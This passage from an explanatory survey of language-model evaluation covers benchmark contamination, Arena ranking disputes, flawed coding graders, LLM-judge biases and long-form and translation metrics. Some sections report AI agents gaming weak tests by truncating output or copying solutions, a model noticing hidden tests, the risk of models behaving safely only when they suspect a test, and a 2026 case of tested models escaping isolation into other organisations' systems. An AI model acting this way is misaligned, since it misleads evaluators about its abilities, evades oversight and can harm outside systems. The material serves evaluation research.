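| NaturalQuestions with the passage | 82.9 | 99.4 | 9.6 |
| NaturalQuestions without the passage | 50.2 | 99.8 | 14.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 97.2 | – | 0.0 |

Testing on many scenarios is little help to someone who reads only the total score. In the run without OpenBookQA, BART averages 83.7% over the ten scenarios, including its zero. A hypothetical model that matched the leaderboard's best score on every scenario would average only 76.7%. Under HELM Lite's rule, mean win rate, BART would score 0.90, because it would win every comparison on nine scenarios and lose every comparison on the tenth.

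Looking at the separate scores helps much more than looking only at the combined one. Guessing would earn about 25% on OpenBookQA, so a score of zero from the apparent leader would make readers suspicious. A suite could apply this check by keeping one or two scenarios private. The check would be weaker for a large contaminated model, which would do reasonably well on the private scenarios and show only a modest gap between its public and private scores.

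The number of scenarios can also overstate a suite's breadth. The two versions of NaturalQuestions share questions, so leaking one largely leaks the other. A larger BART model trained on every scenario except the version without passages still scored 71.4% on that version, compared with 50.2% for the best real model.

Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that they built a worst case. They trained the 69-million-parameter model on the test data for 50 passes, which no developer would do by accident. Their results don't show whether any real entry on HELM's leaderboards was contaminated. They also left out calibration, robustness and fairness, so it is unclear whether HELM's original metrics would have exposed the cheating.

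### Private tests, new questions and contamination checks

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping a test secret blocks only one of five routes by which answers can reach a model.

| What reaches the model | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test item | Training data includes a copy of the benchmark | Keep the test private |
| The item's source | A private medical test draws on published case reports | Control the sources, or write items that combine several |
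| The outcome | A model "predicts" a discovery that its training data already reports | Ask about events that are still open |
| The pattern | New word problems follow a familiar template | Change names and numbers and compare the scores |
| The answer, during the test | An agent finds the solution online | Cut off network access and read the logs |

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that restricted benchmarks can still enter training data indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the questions to its developer. Outsiders also can't check a private test for mistakes, as they can with HELM, which published its prompts and outputs.

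New questions avoid some of these problems, though the best evidence for using them is old. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared datasets released before and after models' training data was collected. On classification tasks that could not have leaked, the models of the time rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Today's models are far more capable, so the result is useful mainly as a warning about how much of a score can come from leaks.

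New questions sometimes repeat old ones. Arena's visitors write prompts every day, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Replacing questions also makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones.

Contamination checks look for signs that a model was trained on a test. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the order of the questions, because a model that has memorised a benchmark file will assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. The method found no sign of widespread word-for-word contamination in the open models it covered, such as Llama 2, apart from one result for Mistral on the science test ARC. It could easily miss a test that appeared only once or twice in the training data, and it isn't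 designed to detect paraphrases.

A more direct check is to prompt a model to recall the benchmark's contents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to prompt three models that are now old, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the benchmark's tasks, which come from real bug reports in open-source software. With up to 15 turns per task, all three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. Such recall is strong evidence of contamination, but a failed attempt proves little, because a model can benefit from text it can't recite.

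Keeping questions secret or writing new ones can't stop an agent from finding the answers during the test. Isolating the agent from the network usually does, but not always. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into other organisations' systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts disagree about whether the break-in reached an answer key, so the case mainly shows that a capable model can escape isolation.

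They also checked what 41 documents disclose about contamination. About half were released by AI organisations, and the rest were evaluation papers. None covered all five routes. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the finer counts are unreliable.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Arena's ratings come from visitors' votes, so models have no answer key to memorise. But developers can use the site to test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues studied about 2 million of Arena's head-to-head contests, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs.

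Testing many variants inflates a rating even if all of them are equally good. Suppose ten variants have a true rating of 1,200, and each measured rating is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A developer with one variant gets 1,210 half the time and 1,190 the other half, for an average of 1,200. With ten variants, the best rating is 1,210 unless all ten come out too low, and the chance of that is

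$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

The developer can therefore publish 1,210 almost every time, without having improved the model at all.

Real errors vary in size, but their typical size is easy to estimate. After 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of several equal variants will on average exceed the true rating by this many points:

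| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, on Arena twice under different names. It received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on Arena, as the paper discloses.

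### The dispute with Arena

In its response, Arena points out that the two ratings for Aya-Vision-8B have overlapping margins of error, so they aren't evidence of a real difference. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a developer who may publish the higher of two ratings gains from random differences, even when the entries are equally good, as these were.

Arena has a better case on the size of the effect. The paper's simulation gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 for ten in another. Arena replies that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require measured ratings with a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than twice what chance produces after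 1,000 votes.

Larger gains are possible if the variants really differ. Arena argues that testing then helps a developer find its best model, which is what a benchmark is for. The chosen model would be better at winning votes on Arena but might not be better elsewhere. The ranking would also still compare one company's choice from 27 variants with another company's only attempt.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replies that it published the policy in March 2024, that any developer may test models privately, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Private tests also give developers more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

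The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena, in its first reply on social media, ignored the point about companies publishing only their best result. Arena has since partly changed its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested before release has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the public version. The new votes dilute the part of the gain that came from chance. If 1,000 votes from the private test count alongside 3,000 new ones, about a quarter of that part remains. But developers may still test several variants, withdraw them and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time.

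### Tuning to the voters' tastes

Meta's Llama 4 also shows how a developer can tune a model to please the voters. In April 2025, Arena said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

To estimate how much such tuning can achieve, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

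| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by an LLM instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how far a model would climb on the real leaderboard. The gains may also extend beyond Arena. Its data consists of requests that people really make, so a model that trains on them may become more helpful in conversation, which MMLU's multiple-choice questions would not measure. The experiment shows that Arena data is valuable to a developer, but it can't show whether training on that data makes a model serve users better or only please voters.

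### Faulty graders in coding benchmarks

Most coding benchmarks grade solutions with programs. An agent receives a description of a bug or a new feature and edits the code, and its solution passes if it satisfies a fixed set of tests. If the tests check too little, the agent can pass without fully fixing the bug or implementing the feature.

In one task, an agent had to produce compressed files, but the test checked only that one file was smaller than another. The agent passed by cutting off the end of the file, which left it unreadable.

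In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system to find such cases. A language model lists the requirements in the task description and writes a new test for any requirement that the agent's code may violate. The test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the agent's code fails it. A second model then checks that the description asks for the behaviour being tested. The researchers audited solutions from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several versions of Claude Opus.

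| Benchmark | Passing solutions audited | Share rejected | Solve rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall figure depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied almost two thirds of the solutions. The verdicts also depend on what counts as a requirement. A reduced version of the system, which reuses tests written for one solution on others, rejected 1,863 solutions on three of the benchmarks, but the full audit confirmed only about half of those rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

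The audit checked only solutions that had passed, so it could only lower scores. The corrected rates are therefore not the models' true solve rates, because graders also reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Often the tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a function name. Because OpenAI chose tasks that models failed, the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the roughly 82 it found are already 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

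OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice later that year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The best models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so they must have passed a good number of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. Others require an unstated detail, which a model can supply if it guesses well or remembers the original code. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

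### Models that recognise a test

Models can also detect that they are being tested. While working on a SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "hidden tests will check new behavior", although it could not see those tests. OpenAI published the passage as evidence of contamination, because the model also reproduced a detail from the software's release notes. The remark shows that the model predicted a hidden grader, but not that it would have written different code for a real user.

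Recognising a test matters less for a mathematics score than for a safety score, because a model that can't solve a problem gains nothing from knowing it is a test. Recognition could make a safety score meaningless, since a model that refuses harmful requests only when it suspects a test would score well on HELM Safety and still be dangerous in use. HELM Safety's prompts are fixed and public, which makes them easier to recognise. Keeping prompts private would help only partly, because a model can recognise the style of a test without having seen the questions.

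## Evaluating long-form generation

Most of the tests described so far ask for a multiple-choice answer, a number, a short phrase or a program that either works or doesn't. People also use language models to write reports, essays, letters and stories, which have no answer key because many different texts can be good responses to the same request. Writing like this, from several paragraphs upwards, is called long-form generation.

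### Why long texts are hard to score

One good report on battery recycling might cover the subject country by country and another process by process, so comparing either with a single reference answer would show little about its quality. A single overall grade also doesn't show whether a report is accurate but badly organised, or pleasant to read but shallow.

A single false claim can matter even when most of a long text is accurate. An investment report in which 78 of 80 factual claims are true is 97.5% accurate, but one of the two errors may be the price on which the investor's decision depends. The sentence with the wrong price reads as smoothly as the rest, so only someone who checks the claims one by one will find it.

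Experts need a long time to evaluate long-form reports. In a benchmark with 100 tasks and 20 models, assigning three experts to each report would require 6,000 readings. At 20 minutes each, that would take 2,000 hours, and every new model would add another 100 hours.

### HELM's summaries and ROUGE-2

The longest texts that HELM's core scenarios required in 2022 were news summaries. With a limit of 128 tokens, a summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article could have only about 100 words. HELM's main quality score for them was ROUGE-2, the overlap in word pairs with a reference summary:

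$$\text{ROUGE-2} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared pairs}}{\text{pairs in the summary} + \text{pairs in the reference}}$$

In an invented example, an article's first sentence is also its reference summary: "The council approved the new bridge on Monday." The sentence has eight words and therefore seven pairs of adjacent words.

| Summary | Pairs | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council rejected the new bridge on Monday. | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
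| On Monday, councillors backed the new bridge. | 6 | 3 | 0.46 |

The first summary copies the article but changes one word, which reverses the meaning. The second is correct but scores much lower because its wording differs from the article's.

Liang and colleagues knew that word overlap had limits, so they added other metrics. One, BERTScore, compares words by meaning instead of spelling. Others estimate how faithful a summary is to the article and how much it copies from the article. The team measured copying because earlier systems had tended to be less faithful when they copied less. They cautioned that some automatic faithfulness metrics may rely mostly on spurious correlations.

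HELM found that the automatic scores largely failed to separate models whose summaries visibly differed in quality. One reason is that the reference summaries for CNN articles are the bullet points the website published alongside each story, and a model can write a better summary that looks nothing like them. HELM also reported no calibration, robustness or fairness scores for summaries, so readers had few other scores to go by.

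Overlap metrics did no better on longer answers. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers and explain their choices. None of the automatic metrics they examined predicted the experts' preferences, although some tracked single aspects such as coherence. The experts' explanations often mentioned completeness, which a metric can't measure by counting shared words.

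### Long input and long output

A model that can read a long text can't necessarily write one, so success on a reading test is weak evidence of writing ability. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) tested models on inputs of up to about 128,000 words, but four of its five tasks require only a letter, a short answer or a passage repeated from the input. The fifth, summarising a novel, requires the model to compose something longer.

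The score for those summaries is ROUGE-L, a relative of ROUGE-2. It is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's summary and the reference, even with other words in between. All 11 models scored below 0.18 out of 1, even GPT-4.1, which got nearly all the multiple-choice questions about novels' plots right. Amazon's Nova Premier came second on those questions but ninth on the summaries. ROUGE-L can't show whether it summarised poorly or described the plots correctly in words that the reference doesn't use.

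The test also replaces the main characters' names, so that models would have to read the novels instead of remembering them. In one example, plainly Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, Mrs Ramsay is called Mrs Bronwyn. A model that knows the novel could probably still recognise it.

### Checking a text claim by claim

Testers can find local errors by splitting a text into single claims and checking each one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) introduced a score of this kind, the share of a text's claims that a trusted source supports. The sentence "Marie Curie was a physicist from Warsaw", for example, contains two claims. When people checked biographies written by the ChatGPT of the time against Wikipedia, it scored 58%. An automated version, in which a language model looks up passages and judges each claim, estimated models' overall scores with an error below 2%. Its verdicts on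 individual claims are less reliable, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score.

Wikipedia doesn't cover most subjects in enough detail to check the claims in long answers, so in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues checked them with web searches instead. Their program, SAFE, agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76. The annotators were crowdworkers, however, so these results don't show that SAFE can replace an expert.

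A plain share also rewards saying very little, because a text with one true claim scores 100%. Wei and colleagues therefore set a number of claims $K$ that a reader would want. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by $K$, up to a maximum of 1, and the score combines it with the share of supported claims in the same way as F1. With $K = 64$, a text with 36 supported claims out of 40 scores

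$$\frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.5625}{0.90 + 0.5625} \approx 0.69$$

The text with a single true claim scores only 0.03. But the choice of $K$ is subjective, and the formula counts a trivial claim as much as an important one.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a metric for research reports with citations. The metric splits a report into claims and tests whether the cited source supports each one. Models often cite a source only the first time they make a claim, so later repetitions can look unsupported. The metric also tests for support rather than truth, so a false claim passes if the cited web page contains the same error.

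None of these methods detects what a text leaves out, and a report made entirely of true claims can still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric lists what a good response to a particular request should contain or do, and a grader marks each item separately. *Thomson* requires that a professional in the same field, but without experience of the narrow topic, be able to use the rubric to score reports correctly. The specialist's knowledge goes into the rubric once, and graders then only need to read carefully. An item such as "is accurate about prices" doesn't meet this requirement, because the grader would have to know the prices. The item should instead state the price, as in "gives the 2025 price as about $4,000 a tonne."

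*ExpertLongBench* (2025) shows why graders should check whether each required part of a text is accurate as well as present. It contains 1,050 samples of professional writing in nine fields, some longer than 5,000 tokens. Its method turns both the model's text and a reference into checklists based on an expert's rubric, then compares them item by item. If the reference gives a patient's medication dose as 500 milligrams and the model's text gives 1,000, the text has covered the item but got it wrong. The 11 models tested often produced text that seemed to contain the required parts but was inaccurate.

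*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) points out that the wording of rubrics is often ambiguous and that most rubrics simply add up weighted points. A rubric for medical advice, for example, might give three points for a clear explanation, three for listing side effects and four for avoiding dangerous drug combinations. An answer that recommends a dangerous combination could still earn six points out of ten, although it deserves none.

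Dhole and colleagues instead write rubrics as short computer programs, which can set the whole score to zero in such a case. On three benchmarks of long responses, the programs captured much of what people preferred without using a language model as grader, and ran 192 times as fast on average. But a fixed program can test only features that its writer thought of and could express in code, so it would be poor at distinguishing a good argument from a bad one with the same outward form.

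### How WildBench turns judgments into a score

HELM Capabilities, Stanford's 2025 general suite, tests dialogue with WildBench, which combines most of the methods above. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

WildBench draws its tasks from a million conversations between real users and chatbots. The team removed very short and very long requests, non-English text, toxic conversations and near-duplicates. Three language models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the team dropped those that all three rated easy. Human reviewers removed nonsensical requests, which left 1,024 tasks. In one of them, a user asks for a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with empirical data and references to ancient Indian history.

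Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted and people reviewed. For the G20 essay, the questions include whether it exceeds 1,200 words and whether it contains the references to Indian history. An LLM judge reads the response with the checklist, lists strengths and weaknesses, and gives a grade $s$ from 1 to 10. A 5 or 6 means a fair response with problems such as factual errors.

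The original leaderboard and HELM convert the grade differently:

$$\text{WB-Score} = 2(s - 5), \qquad \text{HELM score} = \frac{s - 1}{9}$$

Suppose HELM's three judges give a response 7, 8 and 9. The average is 8, so its HELM score is 0.78. WildBench's original formula would give 6, which its leaderboard shows as 60. On that leaderboard, the weakest of 40 models scored 6.2 and the best 65.3. On HELM's scale, the same grades would be 0.48 and 0.81. HELM's scale narrows the differences between models, so WildBench affects the suite's average less than it would on the original scale.

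WildBench also has a pairwise score, WB-Reward. The judge compares a response with one from a baseline model and awards 1 point if it is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, -0.5 if slightly worse and -1 if much worse. The final score is the average over three baselines of different strength. Multiplied by 100, GPT-4o's scores were 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Claude 3 Haiku and 59.3 against Llama 2, for an average of 35.7. Stanford chose the simpler WB-Score, which is also cheaper. It costs about $5 and takes about ten minutes per model, while WB-Reward costs three to four times as much.

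The main evidence for WildBench is its agreement with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. For the top six models, the correlation with Arena's ratings was 0.98 for WB-Reward and 0.95 for WB-Score, ahead of rival benchmarks, but six models are a very small sample. Over all 14 models with complete data, WB-Reward still led with 0.97. WB-Score had 0.94, slightly below the 0.95 of AlpacaEval, a benchmark with much simpler tasks. In a separate comparison, removing the checklists lowered WB-Score's correlation slightly, from 0.925 to 0.905.

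These correlations are based on averages over a thousand tasks. A judge can rank models correctly and still misgrade many individual essays, so the correlations don't justify relying on its grade for a single text. They also reflect the preferences of Arena's voters, who seldom check facts as an expert would.

Even WildBench's outputs are fairly short. Only three of the 40 models wrote responses that averaged more than 3,322 characters, or roughly 550 words.

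### What sways an LLM judge

The case for LLM judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of comparisons between two answers, about as often as people agreed with one another. But LLM judges also tended to favour longer answers, answers shown in a particular position and possibly their own answers.

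To see how much has changed, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same prompts to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge compares two answers, one of which is known to be better. The researchers then change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and see whether the verdict changes. Judges also change their minds at random, so the measure of bias is

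$$E = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$$

where CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the researchers resend the original prompt and RR the share that stay the same after the change. If a judge repeats 97% of its verdicts but keeps only 85% after the change, the excess is 12 in 100.

- **Position:** Swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older two. The best-known bias of LLM judges has almost disappeared in this test.
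- **Length:** GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five newer judges punished it. When the researchers padded the better answer, the judges often switched to the other one.
- **Tone:** Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone still swayed the judges, no less than in 2024.
- **Citations:** Adding an invented citation to the better answer also changed verdicts. This may be sound judgment, since some of the citations were implausible.

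On mathematics and science questions, these changes in length and tone reduced the newer judges' accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. Part of this drop may be justified, because one answer was better only because it was clearer, and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this but had no human ratings of the rewritten answers to test it.

Length still affects some judges' verdicts. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that also process images, found them more sensitive to length than to position, and some strongly preferred the wordier of two equivalent answers. A tester therefore can't know whether a judge rewards or punishes length without measuring it.

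### Judges that grade their own relatives

A judge may also prefer its own text or text from other models by the same company. This bias is hard to prove, because the reports it grades higher may simply be better. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), researchers have dealt with this by using tasks with verifiable answers, where they can see whether the judge favours models from its own family even when they are wrong. That method doesn't work for essays. The paper also cites evidence that judges prefer their own family when they grade with rubrics, so detailed criteria don't remove the problem.

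*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a text as the judge's own or another model's can also shift the verdict in either direction. However, Lukassen and colleagues found no bias in their five newer LLM judges when they labelled answers with the names of famous or obscure models.

In HELM Capabilities, a judge's slight preference for some models could affect the ranking. Stanford CRFM uses three judges, partly to reduce such bias, but all three come from companies with models on the leaderboard, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is both a judge and a ranked model. If it graded its own responses 0.9 points too high on the ten-point scale, the average of the three judges would rise by 0.3 points, the rescaled WildBench score by 0.033 and the mean of the five scenarios by 0.007. That would have been enough to pass the model above it in March 2025,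 which led by only 0.004. There is no evidence that this judge was biased by that much.

### What the corrections achieve

To correct for length, WildBench records a tie when the judge finds one response only slightly better and that response is more than 500 characters longer than the other. Over 14 models, this raised the correlation with Arena's ratings only from 0.973 to 0.976. Arena's voters may like long answers themselves, so this comparison can't show whether the correction makes the scores fairer.

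Asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, cancels any preference for the first or second position but doubles the cost. Lukassen and colleagues tried this with eight "typed decision models", a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict. Averaging the two results changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. These models cost about 1/37 as much as LLM judges, so the extra request is affordable, but they are also easier to bias. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

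Adding more judges reduces the errors that they make independently, but not those that they share. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked models similarly on WildBench, so they recommend using just one judge. But judges that agree can still be wrong. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, typed decision models and LLM judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95.

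More judges do protect against technical failures. Stanford CRFM noticed that a judge sometimes formats its verdict wrongly, which leaves the response without a grade if there is only one judge. With three judges, the other two verdicts are usually still usable.

The most useful way to correct a judge on expert content is to give it the right answer. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 mathematics comparisons in 2023, it misjudged 14 when it had only the two answers and 3 when it also had a reference solution. Today's judges are much better at mathematics, but a reference should still help in any subject that a judge doesn't know well. However, Stanford CRFM found that even with the official answer, the judge for HELM's olympiad problems could misread what the model had answered when the prompt and response were both long.

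### Benchmarks of research reports

The most active area of long-form testing in 2026 is research reports that AI systems write after searching the web. The benchmarks differ mainly in where their criteria come from. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two best-known early ones, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes two others, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. Two newer benchmarks are *FinResearchBench II* (2026), for financial reports, and *DRBench Pro* (2026), which tests professional knowledge.

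| Benchmark | Size | Source of the criteria | How it grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 21,400 questions in 75 fields | Mainly survey articles by experts | Coverage of each rubric item |
| DeepResearch Bench | 100 tasks in 22 domains | A reference report and criteria for each task | Four dimensions, relative to the reference |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 9,430 rubric items | Investigative articles by experts | Pass or fail on each item |
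| ResearchRubrics | 101 requests | Experts | Weighted score over the items |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Requests from real users of a financial service | Agreement among many candidate rubrics | Retained rubric items |
| *DRBench Pro* | – | A tree of connected knowledge | Breadth and depth of coverage |

Writing good criteria takes a lot of work. Those for DeepResearch Bench II took over 400 hours of expert review, even though software had extracted the first drafts. A report passes an item only if it contains the required fact or inference, and numbers have to match exactly. *FinResearchBench II* avoids this work by keeping the rubric items on which a consensus emerges, with no human experts in the final process. That makes it easy to add tasks, but if the systems that propose the items all omit the same point, it won't be in the rubric.

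The grading of ResearchQA also varies. *RubricEM* (2026) uses a subset of 756 questions and has an LLM judge rate how fully a report covers each item, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "completely". A report that half explains a finding gets partial credit, which it would not get under strict pass-or-fail grading.

DeepResearch Bench's main score is called RACE. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) lists its four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, following the instructions and readability. A judge scores the new report and a reference report on criteria written for the task, and the result is

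$$\text{RACE} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score of the report}}{\text{score of the report} + \text{score of the reference}}$$

A score of 50 means the judge rates the report as good as the reference. One example report scored 55.34 overall, so its underlying score was about 24% higher than the reference's. The scale is easy to misread, because a report with twice the reference's underlying score would get only 67.

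None of RACE's four dimensions measures accuracy. DeepResearch Bench has a separate score, FACT, for citations, but developers don't always publish it. The LongCat report, for example, gives RACE results but no FACT results. A system could therefore look strong on this benchmark even if its sources don't support what it writes.

A RACE result also depends on the judge model. *RubricEM* used a Gemini model in May 2026, while the LongCat team used GPT-5.5 in September, and the official leaderboard lists separate reference results for each judge. Scores from different judges can't be compared, even if the tasks and criteria are the same, so naming a single top score for the benchmark is misleading.

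Developers have also started to use rubrics as training rewards, as in *RubricEM*. The LongCat team kept the benchmarks' rubrics and reference reports out of the system's input and used them only for scoring. Even so, a model trained with many similar rubrics may learn to include what they usually list, such as a section on limitations, even when the reader doesn't need it.

### Qualities without a trusted measure

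Insight is one of RACE's four dimensions, but whether an idea is insightful depends on what specialists already know. A judge may reward an analysis that sounds deep but only repeats what is common knowledge in the field. Testing this would require many long reports rated by experts, and such ratings are scarce. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compares judges with human annotations of 200 Chinese research reports written by four AI systems. In its multilingual set, annotators rate each document's structure, presentation and bias from 0 to 10. High agreement on those qualities wouldn't show that a judge can recognise an original idea or a subtle mistake.

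*Thomson* used an LLM judge to rate the relevance of reports, meaning whether they stuck to the question, and nearly all the scores were very high. The paper attributes this to models consistently staying on topic. If so, the measure works but does little to distinguish between models.

*CompareDR* (2026) lists benchmarks that test evidence, citations and expert-level writing, but a report can do well on all of these and still serve its reader poorly, for example by being too long for a manager who has ten minutes to read it. The investor in the earlier example might learn more from a good two-page report than from a twenty-page one.

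Existing evaluations cover long fiction least. None of these report benchmarks includes it, and WildBench's creative tasks usually produce only a page or two. Fact-checking can't assess invented events, and a rubric written in advance can't anticipate the plot. For example, a character may know something in chapter nine that she could not have learned until chapter twelve. A judge model has to track the whole story to notice this, and testing whether it can would require careful human readers.

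## Evaluating translation and generation in many languages

A text can have many good translations, but each has to convey what the source says, so someone who knows both languages can usually point to each error. Translation researchers have based their evaluations on this for decades. General suites have used little of that work, and most of their multilingual tests measure something other than writing.

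### Translation in the general suites

The first version of HELM did not include translation. In 2023 HELM Lite added WMT14, which tests translation from five languages into English with sentences from the 2014 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Palmyra X V3 (72B), made by the company Writer, scored highest, but Liang and colleagues advised readers to take that result "with a grain of salt" because it relied on BLEU-4, a simple word-matching metric. The sentences had also been public for nine years, so models could easily have been trained on them.

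Neither HELM Capabilities nor the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index includes translation, so neither overall score is directly relevant to choosing a model to translate contracts.

### BLEU

BLEU counts how many short word sequences in a translation also appear in a human reference translation. If $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that appear in the reference, the score is

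$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the number of words in the translation and $r$ the number in the reference. The factor BP penalises short translations, because a system could otherwise score well by leaving out the difficult parts. For an eight-word translation with a ten-word reference, BP multiplies the score by about 0.78.

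Suppose the reference is "The minister will visit the flooded villages on Friday." The table shows the matches for two invented translations, ignoring capitalization.

| Sequence length | "The minister will not visit the flooded villages on Friday" | "On Friday the minister is going to the flooded villages" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 2 words | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| 3 words | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
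| 4 words | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |

As with ROUGE-2, the wrong text scores higher than the correct one, which gets 0 because it has no four-word sequence in common with the reference. BLEU works better on a whole test set, where the software adds up the matches across all sentences before calculating the proportion of word sequences that match, so one sentence with few matches has little effect on the score. But a system that consistently words things differently from the reference still loses points.

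Two metrics related to BLEU work for more languages. chrF compares sequences of characters, so a word with the wrong ending gets partial credit, which matters in languages such as Czech where words have many forms. spBLEU compares pieces of words and also works for languages written without spaces.

### Metrics trained on human ratings

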